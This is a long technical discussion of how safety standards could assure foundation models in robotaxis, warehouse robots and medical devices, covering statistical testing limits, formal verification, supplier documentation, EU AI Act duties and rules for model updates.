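| Deployment | The model still meets them in the car, with its own cameras and computer |

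A hazard can influence how a model is trained. For example, a model that recommended drug doses for sepsis recommended a large, sudden change of dose in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for doctors treating the same patients. Such jumps can cause dangerously low or high blood pressure. Changing the model's inputs and adding a penalty for large jumps reduced the figure to 8%, which is still nearly three times the doctors' rate. The comparison measures agreement with doctors, so it doesn't show whether patients would do better.

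AMLAS only partly fits foundation models. A developer can argue that the data for the final, driving-specific training are balanced, but can hardly argue this for millions of pretraining examples that someone else collected for no particular purpose.

The BIG argument (balanced, integrated and grounded), also from York, is meant to fill this gap. It places an ethical argument at the top, a system argument below it, and one or more arguments about models at the bottom. The ethical argument covers, among other things, whether some people bear the risk without any benefit, as pedestrians near a robotaxi may. For a model trained for one purpose, BIG uses AMLAS. For a general-purpose model, it has a separate argument in which the maker claims, for each capability, either that it cannot cause an unacceptable outcome or that controls reduce the risk.

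Habli and colleagues adapted the general-purpose argument from work on catastrophic misuse, and they say that research on such arguments is at an early stage. The argument fits the robotaxi badly because that work concerns dangerous abilities, such as being able to help someone build a weapon, whereas a driving model is usually dangerous because it lacks an ability, such as recognising a person in a wheelchair. So although BIG gives evidence about a pretrained driving model a place in the safety case, it offers little help in deciding what that evidence should be.

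### How long a failure-free test has to be

The most direct evidence for claim E is driving. Suppose that dangerous failures occur at random with a constant average rate of λ per hour. The chance of seeing none in T hours is then e^(−λT). A tester who wants 95% confidence makes the test so long that a car failing at rate λ would get through it only 5% of the time. Solving for T gives:

hours needed = −ln(1 − confidence) / failure rate

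To claim a given average time between failures at 95% confidence, the maker needs a test that lasts about three times that long, because −ln(0.05) is 2.996.

| Failure rate to demonstrate | Failure-free hours at 95% confidence | Time for 100 cars running day and night |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours (claim E) | 3,000 | 30 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 hours (the limit suggested for the China–US project) | 30,000 | 12.5 days |
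| 1 in 1 million hours (claim D) | 3 million | 3.4 years |
| 1 in 10 million hours (the guillotine's limit) | 30 million | 34 years |
| 1 in 100 million hours | 300 million | 340 years |

For extreme risks, Bloomfield and Rushby give one failure in a billion hours as an example of the rate required. Demonstrating that rate would take the same 100 cars 3,400 years.

Butler and Finelli (1993) and Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argued that testing alone cannot establish the very low failure rates required of critical software. Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this argument to driverless cars in a RAND study. They calculated that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that it is no deadlier than American drivers, who cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

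Good products can fail the test too. A car that fails once in 20,000 hours on average is twice as good as the 10,000-hour limit requires, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 hours without a failure. The maker can plan for this by deciding in advance to allow one failure, which lengthens the test to about 47,000 hours. The maker can't restart the test after each failure until the car passes, because a car exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing one attempt but a 51% chance of passing at least one of 14.

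Splitting claim D reduces the driving needed to test it from 3 million hours to 3,000, plus about 3,000 staged encounters with the brake, because claims E and F can be tested instead. But this reduction is valid only if claim G is true, and directly observing how often the model and brake fail together would again take 3 million hours. The maker therefore has to support claim G through the design, with separate sensors and an analysis of shared causes of failure, which will leave some doubt.

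### When the hours stop counting

The calculation holds only if the system stays the same. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that tests support a reliability claim only for the software version tested. Since retraining to fix one mistake can cause others, each new version needs its own test. A maker with 100 test cars could repeat a 30,000-hour test for every monthly release, but not a 3-million-hour test.

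Salako and Muhammad mention statistical methods for carrying over some evidence from the old version if the maker can justify assuming that the change is an improvement. For a retrained foundation model, that assumption is usually in doubt.

The test also has to resemble real use. If heavy rain fell during 2% of the 30,000 hours, the car drove 600 hours in it. Those hours alone support a claim of at most one failure per 200 hours of heavy rain, which is fifty times weaker than the overall result.

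Somebody also has to recognise the failures. When the emergency brake stops the robotaxi, nobody can observe whether the model's path would have hit the pedestrian. Salako and Muhammad describe reconstructing that outcome from data recorded before the intervention, but warn that the result depends on the simulation used.

### Adding prior belief

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. Bayesian inference combines what they already believe with the test results, but it normally needs a complete prior distribution, which gives a probability for every possible failure rate. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns that such detailed assumptions are dangerous when a test produces few or no failures, because the assumptions then largely determine the conclusion.

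In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the beliefs she can justify, rather than a full prior distribution. The method then uses whichever prior distribution consistent with those beliefs gives the least favourable result (*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, 2020).

A simple version illustrates this. Before the test, the assessor has confidence θ that the failure rate is at most ε, and she wants to claim that it is at most a looser limit b. In the worst case, the good part of her belief sits exactly at ε and all her doubt sits just above b. After T failure-free hours, her confidence in the claim is at least:

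θe^(−εT) / (θe^(−εT) + (1 − θ)e^(−bT))

Suppose ε is one failure in 100,000 hours and b is one in 10,000.

| Confidence in ε before the test | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence in b |
|---|---|
| 90% | 8,300 |
| 70% | 23,300 |
| 50% | 32,700 |
| 10% | 57,100 |

An assessor who starts at 90% needs about a quarter of the 30,000 hours in the classical test, while one who starts at 50% needs slightly more than the classical test. (The two kinds of 95% are not quite the same. The classical one describes how often a bad car would pass, while the Bayesian one describes how strongly the assessor should believe the claim.)

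So a good reason for starting at 90% saves more than 20,000 hours of driving. The maker of a conventional brake controller might justify that starting point with years of service from similar products. A new foundation model has no comparable history, and its developers' enthusiasm is not a substitute for one. Even a strong initial belief doesn't make the most demanding claims practical to test by driving. If both rates are 10,000 times lower, the assessor who starts at 90% still needs 83 million hours.

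The records also have to be detailed enough. Salako and Muhammad give an illustrative log of 50,000 decisions by a safety monitor under one narrow set of conditions, such as dry city streets by day, a speed of 10 to 15 metres per second and one software version. The monitor intervened needlessly twice and allowed a dangerous plan twice. A coarser log would record only that the monitor failed four times, and Salako and Muhammad show that even an assessor who tries to use such a log cautiously can reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion.

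Even 50,000 decisions may be less evidence than they seem. At ten decisions a second, they cover less than an hour and a half, and consecutive decisions concern almost the same scene.

### Simulation and scenarios

Simulation can concentrate on rare events. Suppose a motorcycle cuts in sharply once in 1,000 hours of real driving, and the simulated car crashes in 3 of 10,000 such cut-ins. The estimated crash rate from these cut-ins is 0.0003 × 0.001 per hour, or three crashes in 10 million hours. Encountering 10,000 cut-ins on real roads would take 10 million hours of driving.

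The estimate depends on the assumed frequency of cut-ins and on how closely the simulated motorcycle, road and camera images resemble real ones. Real measurements have to support both. The estimate also covers only this scenario, and testers will not find a hazard that the simulator cannot produce, even in a million simulated hours.

Scenario coverage has a similar limit. A maker can show that it tested every scenario on a list, such as a child running out between parked cars, but not that the list is complete. Salako and Muhammad cite a call for firmer statistics on when scenario testing may stop and how much risk remains afterwards.

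The difficulty of each scenario also matters. Habli and colleagues describe tests of several classifiers on images with gradually increasing haze, blur or loss of contrast. As the haze thickened, a different classifier became the most accurate. A maker that chooses its model by accuracy on clear images may therefore choose the wrong one for fog.

### Uncertainty estimates and interpretability

Some networks also estimate how likely each output is to be wrong. These estimates are well calibrated if, for example, 99% of the detections marked "99% certain" are correct. But a network can be well calibrated overall and poorly calibrated in some conditions. Suppose a network marks 10,000 detections as 99% certain. Of the 9,000 made in dry weather, 99.9% are correct, but of the 1,000 made in rain, only 91% are. Overall, 99.0% are correct, but the error rate in rain is 9%, nine times the estimated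 1%. The estimates also don't cover pedestrians the network misses completely, because there is no detection to mark as uncertain.

Interpretability researchers might find a pattern in the latent representation that appears whenever a pedestrian is in view. If they suppress the pattern and the car no longer brakes, they have good evidence that the model uses it in those scenes. They can't infer a failure rate from this, or rule out that the model relies on something else at night.

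Such research is more useful when it finds a problem than when it finds none. If the pattern doesn't appear for people in wheelchairs, the maker has found a likely hazard and can test for it on the road. A standard could therefore require makers to follow up such findings without accepting reassuring ones as proof of safety.

### How far formal verification reaches

Formal verification proves mathematically that a network's output has a stated property for every input in a stated set, which no amount of testing can do. Researchers compare their tools in a yearly competition. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report on eight teams and 25 sets of problems. In 2026 there were eleven teams. These are some of the results from Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of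 Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*:

| Network | Parameters | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, for avoiding collisions between aircraft | 13,000 | All 186 problems settled: 139 proofs, 47 counterexamples |
| Two small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 of 200 proved by one tool, 123 by the next best |
| Traffic sign recognisers | 0.9–1.7 million | No proofs; counterexamples for 36 of 45 problems |
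| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | All 18 problems proved |

VGG-16 is the largest network in the organisers' overview, and its set of problems dates from 2022, so the maximum network size has not grown in four years. Alpamayo R1, with 10 billion parameters, is about 70 times larger. The two vision transformers are a closer comparison because large vision-language models also use transformers. Alpamayo R1 has about 130,000 times as many parameters as the larger one.

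Besides size, another obstacle is that most of the proofs on images concern tiny changes to a single picture. For the vision transformers, a tool had to prove that the label stays the same if every pixel value changes by at most 1/255 of its range. In a set of problems about indoor robots, the camera moves by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre. Neither kind of proof covers falling snow or a different photograph. To prove that a network detects every pedestrian, somebody would first have to define mathematically which images contain one, and nobody knows how to do that.

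The tools can be wrong. Eight of the 13 gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner gave one such answer. The perfect score on the vision transformers also calls for caution, because the proposers had removed most of the problems with known counterexamples. This set may therefore not expose a tool that wrongly reports a proof, and the tool with the perfect score made ten errors elsewhere. Many tools also assume exact arithmetic, whereas a car's computer rounds its numbers.

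Formal verification is more promising for small guards. One set of 12 problems required proofs about networks of 1,000 to 4,000 parameters that act as safety certificates for simple control tasks. The proofs had to cover the whole range of permitted states, and three tools settled all 12 problems. Such proofs could support claim F about the emergency brake, but they are far from supporting claim E about the model.

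### Arguments that confirm what their authors believe

Bloomfield and Rushby warn that AI assurance can address the wrong risks, use techniques too weak for the risks it does address, or fail to communicate its claims. They wrote mainly about the safety frameworks of AI laboratories but drew on experience with aircraft and nuclear plants. Their warnings also apply to a robotaxi.

Some regard complacency and confirmation bias as the primary hazards of assurance. For example, a team that believes its robotaxi is safe might choose test routes where the car drives well and treat every near miss as proof that the safety margins work. Each document in the safety case may be accurate, but the case as a whole restates what the team believed at the start.

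One remedy is to ask how much a piece of evidence favours a claim over its opposite. For example, one car might fail on average once in 10,000 hours and another once in 1,000. The better car has a 74% chance of completing 3,000 hours without a failure, and the worse one has a 5% chance, so completing that test without a failure favours the claim that a car is the better one by about 15 to 1. A flawless one-hour demonstration for journalists favours that claim by only about 1.001 to 1, so it shouldn't change anyone's mind, even though it could also be called "evidence of safe driving".

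Bloomfield and Rushby also say that black-box methods, such as random testing and deliberate attempts to make a model fail, deliver "very low confidence". They are right for a claim of one failure in 100 million hours, but this is too sweeping for a modest claim like E, which 3,000 representative hours can support. They add that critical systems need different methods from everyday ones, not just more effort with the same methods.

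Their remedy is structured doubt, which a standard could require. In their approach, called Assurance 2.0, anyone can attach a "defeater" to any part of the argument. A defeater is a claim that expresses a specific doubt. For claim E, three defeaters might be:

- the test routes avoided schools at closing time;
- the test cars had cleaner cameras than the taxis will have;
- the developers tested the full-precision model, but the taxis use a quantised one.

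The maker has to refute each defeater or openly accept it as a remaining risk. A separate team can also write a counter-case, which argues that the car is unsafe. An assessor can check whether each doubt has an answer backed by evidence.

A developer could deliberately list only weak doubts about the system's safety and refute them all. The assessor should therefore write her own list before reading the developer's, and she should not work for the team that built the model. These steps make bias harder to hide but don't remove it, because engineers with similar training may overlook the same problem.

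Bloomfield and Rushby consider an argument finished only when the people making it cannot conceive of any new information that would change their judgement. Claim F might come close to this if the brake is simple, but Claim E can't, because we can always imagine a street scene that is new to the model. For the model, a safety standard could instead require a list of the remaining doubts and an explanation of what would protect people if each one proved true.

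### Evidence for low and high integrity levels

A standard could set its cutoff according to how much testing each safety integrity level (SIL) requires. For a protective function that acts on demand, such as an emergency brake, the number of failure-free demands needed for 95% confidence rises tenfold with each SIL, as does the required risk reduction.

| Level | Failure-free demands for the minimum risk reduction | What a standard could require if the function uses a learned component |
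|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | About 30 | A safety case, data records, and tests broken down by operating condition |
| SIL 2 | About 300 | The same, plus a statistical test planned in advance, defeaters and independent review |
| SIL 3 | About 3,000 | A conventional safeguard that reaches the level without relying on the learned component |
| SIL 4 | About 30,000 | The same, with formal proof of the safeguard's logic where possible |

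These numbers are minimums. The pressure valve with a risk reduction factor of 150, for example, would need about 450 failure-free demands. Each demand has to be independent and representative, so 300 runs past the same dummy do not count as 300 demands. The numbers also don't replace the reviews and process rules that IEC 61508 requires for software.

At SIL 1 and 2, it is practical for a maker to repeat the test for every new version of the model. At SIL 3, a maker could run 3,000 tests of one narrow function, such as stopping a blade when a hand appears, but would struggle to show that 3,000 street scenes represent a whole city. An exception for narrow functions would therefore be reasonable.

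A model that drives continuously needs a failure rate per hour instead. A standard could accept test driving as the main evidence for claims no stricter than about one dangerous failure in 10,000 hours. For stricter claims about the car as a whole, the maker would have to divide the claim between the model and the safeguard, as in the robotaxi example, and show that the two do not fail together.

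Simulation, uncertainty estimates and interpretability findings would be useful at every level, especially when they reveal a problem. They could also help to justify a prior belief, which could shorten testing. But a maker could not combine them to reach SIL 3, because they can all depend on the same assumption about what the car will encounter on the road.

Some products, such as the hospital robot that may deliver the wrong drug, have no workable safeguard. For these products, no evidence available today supports a high integrity level for a foundation model, and the standard should state this instead of allowing a longer safety case.

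## Models bought from a supplier and changed after approval

The maker of a warehouse robot will probably buy or download a foundation model rather than train its own. It will then adapt the model to the warehouse and be responsible for any injury the robot causes. The firm that trained the model may not know that anyone has put it in a robot, so it can't know which of the model's mistakes would hurt someone. Both firms may also keep changing the model after an assessor has approved the robot.

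### Upstream and downstream safety

McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, distinguish between safety work on a general model and safety work on a system in use. Upstream safety covers the model before anyone has chosen an application. For example, its developers test whether the model could help someone build a weapon. Downstream safety covers the product where it is used. A humanoid robot in a care home needs limits on its force because frail people may move unpredictably. In a factory, the most important protection for the same robot may be a way to disable its autonomy before maintenance staff approach.

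Test results for a general model are hard to apply to a product built on it. McDermid and colleagues note that a product may be allowed one unsafe failure in a million operations, while in tests of general models, tens of percent of attempts to get round their restrictions succeed. Whether that success rate is alarming depends on what the model controls, which these tests mostly leave out.

They suggest joining the two with "deviation classes", which are general ways a model departs from what people intended. One class is distributional shift, where the model receives inputs unlike its training data. The product's engineers would then ask how each class could affect their product. If a driving model trained in France is used in Germany, they would check whether the signs differ, whether identical signs mean the same thing, and whether the signs are the same size, since a smaller sign can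 be read only from closer up.

A supplier could provide such a list without knowing the product. Suppose the supplier's tests show that a vision-language model sometimes confuses left and right. This hardly matters in a robot that only lifts the box in front of it, but it is dangerous in one that obeys "pass to the left of the worker". McDermid and colleagues call the idea speculative, partly because it's unclear what a general model deviates from when nobody has specified its task. They also expect engineers to need software for much of this analysis because the models change so fast.

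### Parts made for an unknown vehicle

Carmakers have long bought parts from suppliers who didn't know which vehicle the parts would go into. ISO 26262 allows a supplier to develop such a part as a "safety element out of context". The supplier writes down assumptions about the vehicle, such as "the vehicle cuts the motor's power within 50 milliseconds of an alarm", and develops the part to an assumed integrity level. The carmaker then has to confirm that each assumption holds in its own design, or deal with any mismatch.

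Analysing a part without knowing which system it will go into is difficult even when the part is simple. One of the three York researchers advised on a flat electric motor for cars. A car might have one motor per wheel, one for the rear axle and one for each front wheel, or motors only at the back. Analysing all these layouts was more complex than analysing one actual car. The problem is harder for a vision-language model because nobody can list all its uses, while the motor has only a handful of possible layouts.

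Suppose the warehouse robot uses such a model to detect people near its path. The supplier and the maker could try to agree on these assumptions (the figures are invented):

| Assumption | Can the maker confirm it? |
|---|---|
| The camera delivers at least 1,280 × 720 pixels | Yes, by inspecting the camera |
| The robot stores the weights with 8 bits each | Yes, by inspecting the compiled model |
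| The robot stops if no answer arrives within 0.2 seconds | Yes, by delaying the answer |
| A separate sensor stops the robot before it touches anyone | Yes, by making the model report an empty aisle |
| The warehouse looks enough like the training data | No, because nobody knows how much likeness is enough |
| Fine-tuning keeps the abilities that the supplier tested | Only by testing them again afterwards |
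| The supplier has listed every important kind of mistake | No |

The maker can confirm assumptions about the equipment around the model but not about the model's competence. Advani and colleagues found that a measure of unfamiliarity is not a reliable substitute for confirming competence.

The supplier can still promise a measured result. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) cites a framework by Burton and others for automated driving, in which a contract states what a component guarantees under defined assumptions. For the robot, the supplier could guarantee that the model detects at least 99.5% of standing adults within 8 metres, on a named set of test images and under the first two assumptions in the table. This guarantee would not cover a worker kneeling behind a pallet, and the maker could see that from the contract.

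An element out of context also has to come from a supplier that followed ISO 26262 while developing it. A company that trains a driving model to sell to carmakers could do this. But when someone downloads a general model for use in a robot, the model's developer has not followed the standard, and nobody can add the missing process afterwards.

### Software of unknown provenance

IEC 62304, the standard for medical device software, starts from the less flattering assumption that the supplier followed no safety process at all. It calls such a component software of unknown provenance (SOUP). Stirbu, Granlund and colleagues (2021), in *Extending SOUP to ML Models When Designing Certified Medical Systems*, list the duties of a manufacturer that uses one. It has to:

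- specify what the component must do, how well, and on what hardware;
- plan its integration, testing and risk management;
- evaluate the faults that the supplier publishes;
- analyse the risk of changes to the component;
- keep a register of all such components.

Stirbu and colleagues argue that a bought model counts as SOUP whether it arrives as a software library, as data loaded at runtime or as an online service. They want the supplier's documents to describe at least the input data, the algorithm's design and the decisions it outputs. If the supplier provides validation data, the manufacturer should run the model on that data to check that it integrated the model correctly. This check would reveal, for example, that the robot's software swaps the red and blue channels of each image, but it wouldn't show that the model is good enough for a warehouse.

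Most of these duties work for a vision-language model because the maker can carry them out alone. Reviewing published faults works less well. A published fault in an ordinary software library might be "crashes if the file name is longer than 255 characters", which anyone can reproduce and the supplier can fix. A problem with a vision-language model might be "sometimes misses kneeling people in poor light", which has no sharp boundary, and the supplier of a general model may not regard it as a fault.

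Online services are harder still. *On Medical Device Software CE Compliance and Conformity Assessment* (2021) concludes that a manufacturer that treats a cloud platform's components as SOUP must apply all the SOUP requirements and document the evidence. If the supplier replaces the model without changing its web address, the register will still list the old model.

Salako and Muhammad mention that ISO 26262's own process for pre-existing software includes arguments that a component is proven in use. Makers should be careful with this argument, because even if millions of people have used a vision-language model to describe holiday photographs, that is very weak evidence of how well it detects workers in an aisle.

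### What EU law makes a supplier disclose

The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to inform the firms that build on them. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, the information must give those firms "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and enable them to meet their own duties under the Act. It must also contain the items in the European Commission's *Annex XII*. Compared with what a hazard analysis needs, they leave large gaps:

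| What the analyst needs | What the supplier has to provide |
|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs | Their type, format and maximum size |
| Blocks and interfaces | "The architecture and number of parameters", with no level of detail stated |
| Training data | Type, origin and how the provider selected them, where applicable |
| Intended uses | The tasks, and the kinds of system the model can go into |
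| Kinds of mistake and how often they occur | No listed item; some could count as "limitations" |
| Test results | No listed item; authorities can request them |
| Earlier models that this one descends from | No listed item |
| Warning before a change | No listed item, but the provider must keep the documents up to date |

An analyst could use this information to connect the model correctly and draw it as a box in a control diagram, but not to fill in the rows of an FMEA. The duty to explain limitations might cover the missing information, but a sentence such as "the model can make mistakes in unusual scenes" might satisfy it, and the provider may protect its trade secrets. The Code of Practice that the Act allows providers to rely on isn't much more specific, since signatories commit to giving downstream firms "relevant information", according to ETO AGORA's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice,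 Transparency Chapter*.

The missing item on a model's ancestry matters when a maker buys its driving model from one company and its monitor from another. McDermid and colleagues warn that both could be fine-tuned versions of the same base model and share its limits. Without that item, the maker might never find out that the two are related.

These duties largely do not apply to two groups of models. A model trained only for driving may not be general enough to count as general-purpose. Open-source models whose weights, architecture and usage information are public are exempt unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The open-source exemption may do little harm to safety, because a maker that has the weights can run any test, disturb any interface and keep the same version for ten years. A customer of an online service gets better documentation but needs the supplier's help to do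 any of this.

### Fine-tuning, quantisation and new base versions

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on the product maker's own data, such as pictures of its warehouse. Like any retraining, it can fix one weakness and create another, and the supplier's test results cover only the model as it was before fine-tuning.

Quantisation also means that the supplier tested a different model from the one in the product, but the maker can at least run the original and quantised models on the same images and examine every case where their outputs differ.

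A new base version may have different training data and a different structure, and the maker has to repeat its fine-tuning on it. The new version is best treated as a new component, even if the supplier presents it as a small upgrade. The maker can also change a model's behaviour without changing the weights, by rewording the standing instructions the model receives with every image. The product's bill of materials therefore has to include these instructions too, as *Lifting the Veil on Composition, Risks, and Mitigations* (2024) suggests.

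### Approving a change before it exists

Regulators of physical products have traditionally examined a product once, before sale, and given later updates less scrutiny. In December 2022, Congress added another route to US medical device law, the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer submits the plan with the device. Once the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new application. The FDA's non-binding guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), explains the plan for AI.

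The December 2024 version of the FDA's guidance divides a plan into three parts. The description of modifications lists the changes the manufacturer intends to make. The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will develop and test them, with acceptance criteria fixed in advance. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes. Releasing a retrained model that misses a criterion would deviate from the plan, which would generally make it illegal to sell the device.

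The guidance recommends test data that are independent of the training data and generally come from different sites. It also covers models that update automatically. Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance On AI For Medical Devices* (2025) adds that manufacturers should assess the changes together as well as one by one. This guards against slow decline. If each of ten updates is allowed to be 2% worse than the last in some respect, the tenth can be 22% worse than the device the agency examined.

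Such a plan suits a maker that retrains its own model with more data of a known kind, but it works poorly for a new base version from a supplier, because the plan has to specify the changes and only the supplier knows what those changes will be.

### Software updates for vehicles

Carmakers in many countries follow UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), issued by the UN's Economic Commission for Europe. Zastrow (2021), of the carmaker Stellantis, describes its aim as ensuring that a vehicle's software stays compliant with the vehicle's type approval, the official permission to sell that model of vehicle. In the EU it has applied to new mass-produced cars built in a single stage since July 2026, if their makers send out updates that affect approved characteristics, according to VCA's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*. (The VCA is the British approval authority.)

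The authority mainly audits the maker's process for managing updates. For each update, the maker must record its purpose, which functions it may affect, whether any of them are type-approved, and that the update has passed verification and validation. An identification number, the RXSWIN, links the software to the approvals it affects. The maker must also consider whether an update means "test results no longer cover the vehicle".

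That last check is the right one for a retrained model, and the answer is usually yes, because testing one version doesn't establish the reliability of the next. But the regulation was written for vehicle software in general and doesn't explain how to decide. A carmaker could reason that retraining added no function and changed no interface, wrongly conclude that the old results still apply, and document the decision carefully.

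Newer UN rules, adopted on 24 June 2026, cover fully automated driving. They require audited safety management throughout the system's life, continuous monitoring and reporting after release, and recorded driving data. Reports give different dates for when the rules take effect. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027, while WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gives an expected date about a month after adoption.

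### Better on average, worse at roundabouts

The robotaxi in the earlier example has an end-to-end driving model and a separate emergency brake. The figures here are invented, and all are per million hours of driving. The safety case allows the model to plan a path into a person at most 1,000 times and the car to hit someone at most once. The maker then retrains the model with more scenes of pedestrians.

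| Where the person is | Dangerous paths, old → new model | Share missed by the brake | Collisions, old → new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the road straight ahead | 780 → 400 | 1 in 2,000 | 0.39 → 0.20 |
| At the exit of a roundabout | 20 → 100 | 1 in 50 | 0.40 → 2.00 |
| Total | 800 → 500 | | 0.79 → 2.20 |

The new model plans far fewer dangerous paths, yet the car hits people almost three times as often, which is above the allowed rate. The brake's radar faces forward, so it often misses people who come into view from the side as the car turns, and the new model makes a larger share of its mistakes in those turns. Although nobody has changed the brake, it now misses about 1 in 227 of the people it is needed for, compared with 1 in 1,013 before.

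A 3,000-hour road test would probably not reveal that the new model is worse at roundabouts. On average, the new model would plan 1.5 dangerous paths in that time and the old one 2.4, so the update would look like an improvement. There is a 74% chance that none of the new model's dangerous paths would occur at a roundabout. Simulating encounters with people at roundabout exits would be more likely to reveal the problem. If the car has one such encounter an hour on the road, 100,000 simulated encounters would produce about two failures with the old model and ten with the new one.

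The maker doesn't have to start again from the beginning:

| Analysis or test | After this retraining |
|---|---|
| Hazard analysis and its grades | Keep; speeds, roads and injuries are the same |
| Scenarios for how the model could cause harm | Review |
| Architecture file | Update the data records; test again what each block does |
| Catalogue of failures inside the model | Keep the list; repeat the fault injection for the most severe ones |
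| Tests of the model | Repeat on the quantised version in the car, with results for each situation |
| Any monitor that reads the model's internal features | Measure its misses and false alarms again |
| Proof of the braking rule | Keep |
| The brake's miss rate and its independence from the model | Recalculate for the situations in which the new model fails |

The last row is easy to skip because the brake is unchanged. It is also where the problem shows up.

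The maker could reject the update, keep the taxis away from roundabouts, or add a side-facing radar. If the extra radar cut the miss rate to 1 in 2,000 everywhere, the car with the new model would hit someone 0.25 times in a million hours, and even roundabouts would be safer than before the update. A rule that banned any update that did worse in any situation would have blocked this improvement. It would also block many harmless updates by chance. With 200 situations and a test that wrongly signals a decline 5% of the time, a model that is no worse anywhere would trigger about ten false alarms.

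But a limit on only the total number of dangerous paths would have let the bad update through. It is sensible to set a limit for each serious situation before retraining, as in a change control plan, and to apply the limits to the whole car.

### Terms for suppliers and rules for updates

A standard could require the maker to lock the version of every model that affects safety. The product would check a digital fingerprint of the model's weights and standing instructions at start-up, run only the locked version, and log the version with its driving records. An online model could be used in a safety function only if its supplier keeps that exact version available and gives notice before withdrawing it.

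The maker and supplier would also sign a contract of assumptions listing the conditions that the maker can confirm, the results the supplier guarantees under those conditions, the known deviation classes and the model's ancestry. The supplier would have to report new kinds of failure and upcoming changes. Many suppliers of general models will refuse, since a robot maker is a small customer that brings an unusually high risk of lawsuits. The standard should then let the maker treat the model as software of unknown provenance, do all the testing itself, and rely on a safeguard that works without the model. Otherwise, the requirement would mostly exclude small manufacturers, who have the least bargaining power.

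Before each change, the maker would go through a table like the one for the robotaxi and give a reason for everything it keeps. The assessor could ask for the evidence behind any "keep". In regression tests, the maker would compare the new model with both the version the assessor approved and the latest one. Part of the test set should stay fixed so that results are comparable, and part should be new each time, because developers who keep tuning against the same scenes eventually get a model that does well on those scenes but not necessarily on others.

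Monitoring in the field catches some problems that the tests miss, if the maker counts the right events. With the bad update, a fleet of 1,000 robotaxis that each drive ten hours a day would have a collision only about every 45 days. But its emergency brakes would intervene at roundabouts about seven times in the first week, compared with once or twice under the old model. A standard could therefore require makers to record interventions by situation and to release updates to a small part of the fleet first. Problems would take longer to detect in the smaller group, but fewer people would be exposed to them.

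The maker also needs a way to restore the previous version. UL, a certification company, notes that under Regulation 156 a vehicle must be able to return to its previous state if an update fails or stops halfway. A standard could extend this requirement to updates that install correctly but make the vehicle drive badly. If the old version is also dangerous, the maker can restrict the conditions of use, for example by routing the taxis around roundabouts, while it tests the repaired model.

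## How such requirements could be written and enforced

Once a committee agrees on what makers should do, it must write clauses that an assessor can check. A clause can specify a design (prescriptive), the work the maker must carry out (process-based), or the result the maker must show (goal-based). The clause then needs legal force and someone competent to check the product against it.

### One hazard, three clauses

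Suppose a foundation model steers a warehouse robot, which may drive into a worker whom the model has not detected. Here is an invented clause of each kind:

| Form | Sample clause |
|---|---|
| Prescriptive | The robot shall have a laser scanner that cuts the motor's power when an object is within the robot's stopping distance. The signal shall not pass through the computer that runs the foundation model. |
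| Process-based | The manufacturer shall record the postures, positions and lighting in which the model may miss a person, and its measure against each. It shall repeat this analysis after every retraining. |
| Goal-based | The manufacturer shall demonstrate, with 95% confidence, that the robot injures a person by collision at most once in a million operating hours in the warehouses for which it is intended. |

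The prescriptive clause is the easiest to check. The assessor traces the scanner's cable, makes the model report an empty aisle, puts a dummy in the robot's path and measures where the robot stops. She doesn't need to understand neural networks. But a scanner that sweeps a single plane 20 centimetres above the floor will not detect an arm reaching out of a shelf at waist height, so a robot can meet the clause and still hit the arm. The clause also excludes a maker whose depth camera would have detected the arm.

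To check compliance with the process-based clause, the assessor reads the records and compares their dates with those of the software releases. She can then pick an entry, such as "kneeling, poor light", and ask the engineers to repeat the test behind it. This shows whether they did the work and, to some extent, how well. But a maker can meet the clause and still sell a dangerous robot, because the clause sets no limit on how often the model may miss a kneeling worker.

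The goal-based clause sets that limit and leaves the design open. Showing that the limit is met by testing alone would take 3 million hours without an injury, so the maker has to combine several kinds of evidence, and the assessor has to judge whether together they are enough. The assessor would need to understand warehouses, statistics and neural networks. A less expert assessor might accept a well-written argument with a serious flaw, and two good assessors might disagree.

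Some goals cannot be checked. In slides, the FIA (2021), the international motoring federation, proposes that "any AI should not harm people", which no test could establish.

A UN rule on driver assistance, published in the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, uses softer wording. A system that starts a manoeuvre itself "shall be designed to" follow national traffic rules. The drafters concede that full compliance may not be achievable because the rules vary so much between countries. An assessor therefore judges the design rather than every outcome. That is defensible while a driver remains responsible, but it would let a robotaxi's manufacturer use evidence of careful design work to defend itself after a collision.

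A standard can combine the three forms by setting a goal and accepting a named design as one way to meet it. The robot's maker could then fit the scanner or show that its camera protects people at least as well. This helps small firms without statisticians, though the committee would first have to fix the gap at waist height.

### Should a standard prescribe the architecture?

Supporters of prescribing an architecture can point out that it is easy to check. They can also point out that test driving cannot establish a very low failure rate. A claim of such a rate therefore has to rest on the design, which is a good reason for a standard to specify what the design must include.

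Opponents reply that the technology changes too fast. GenAD, published in 2024, was built around a U-Net, but GAIA-2, a year later, did not use one, so a clause on how to protect the U-Net would soon have been out of date. The FIA slides accordingly favour technology-neutral minimum requirements, with real-world tests, simulations and audits that treat the system as a black box. Yet the same slides would forbid functions that keep learning in operation, so even supporters of neutrality seem to make exceptions for designs they consider impossible to check.

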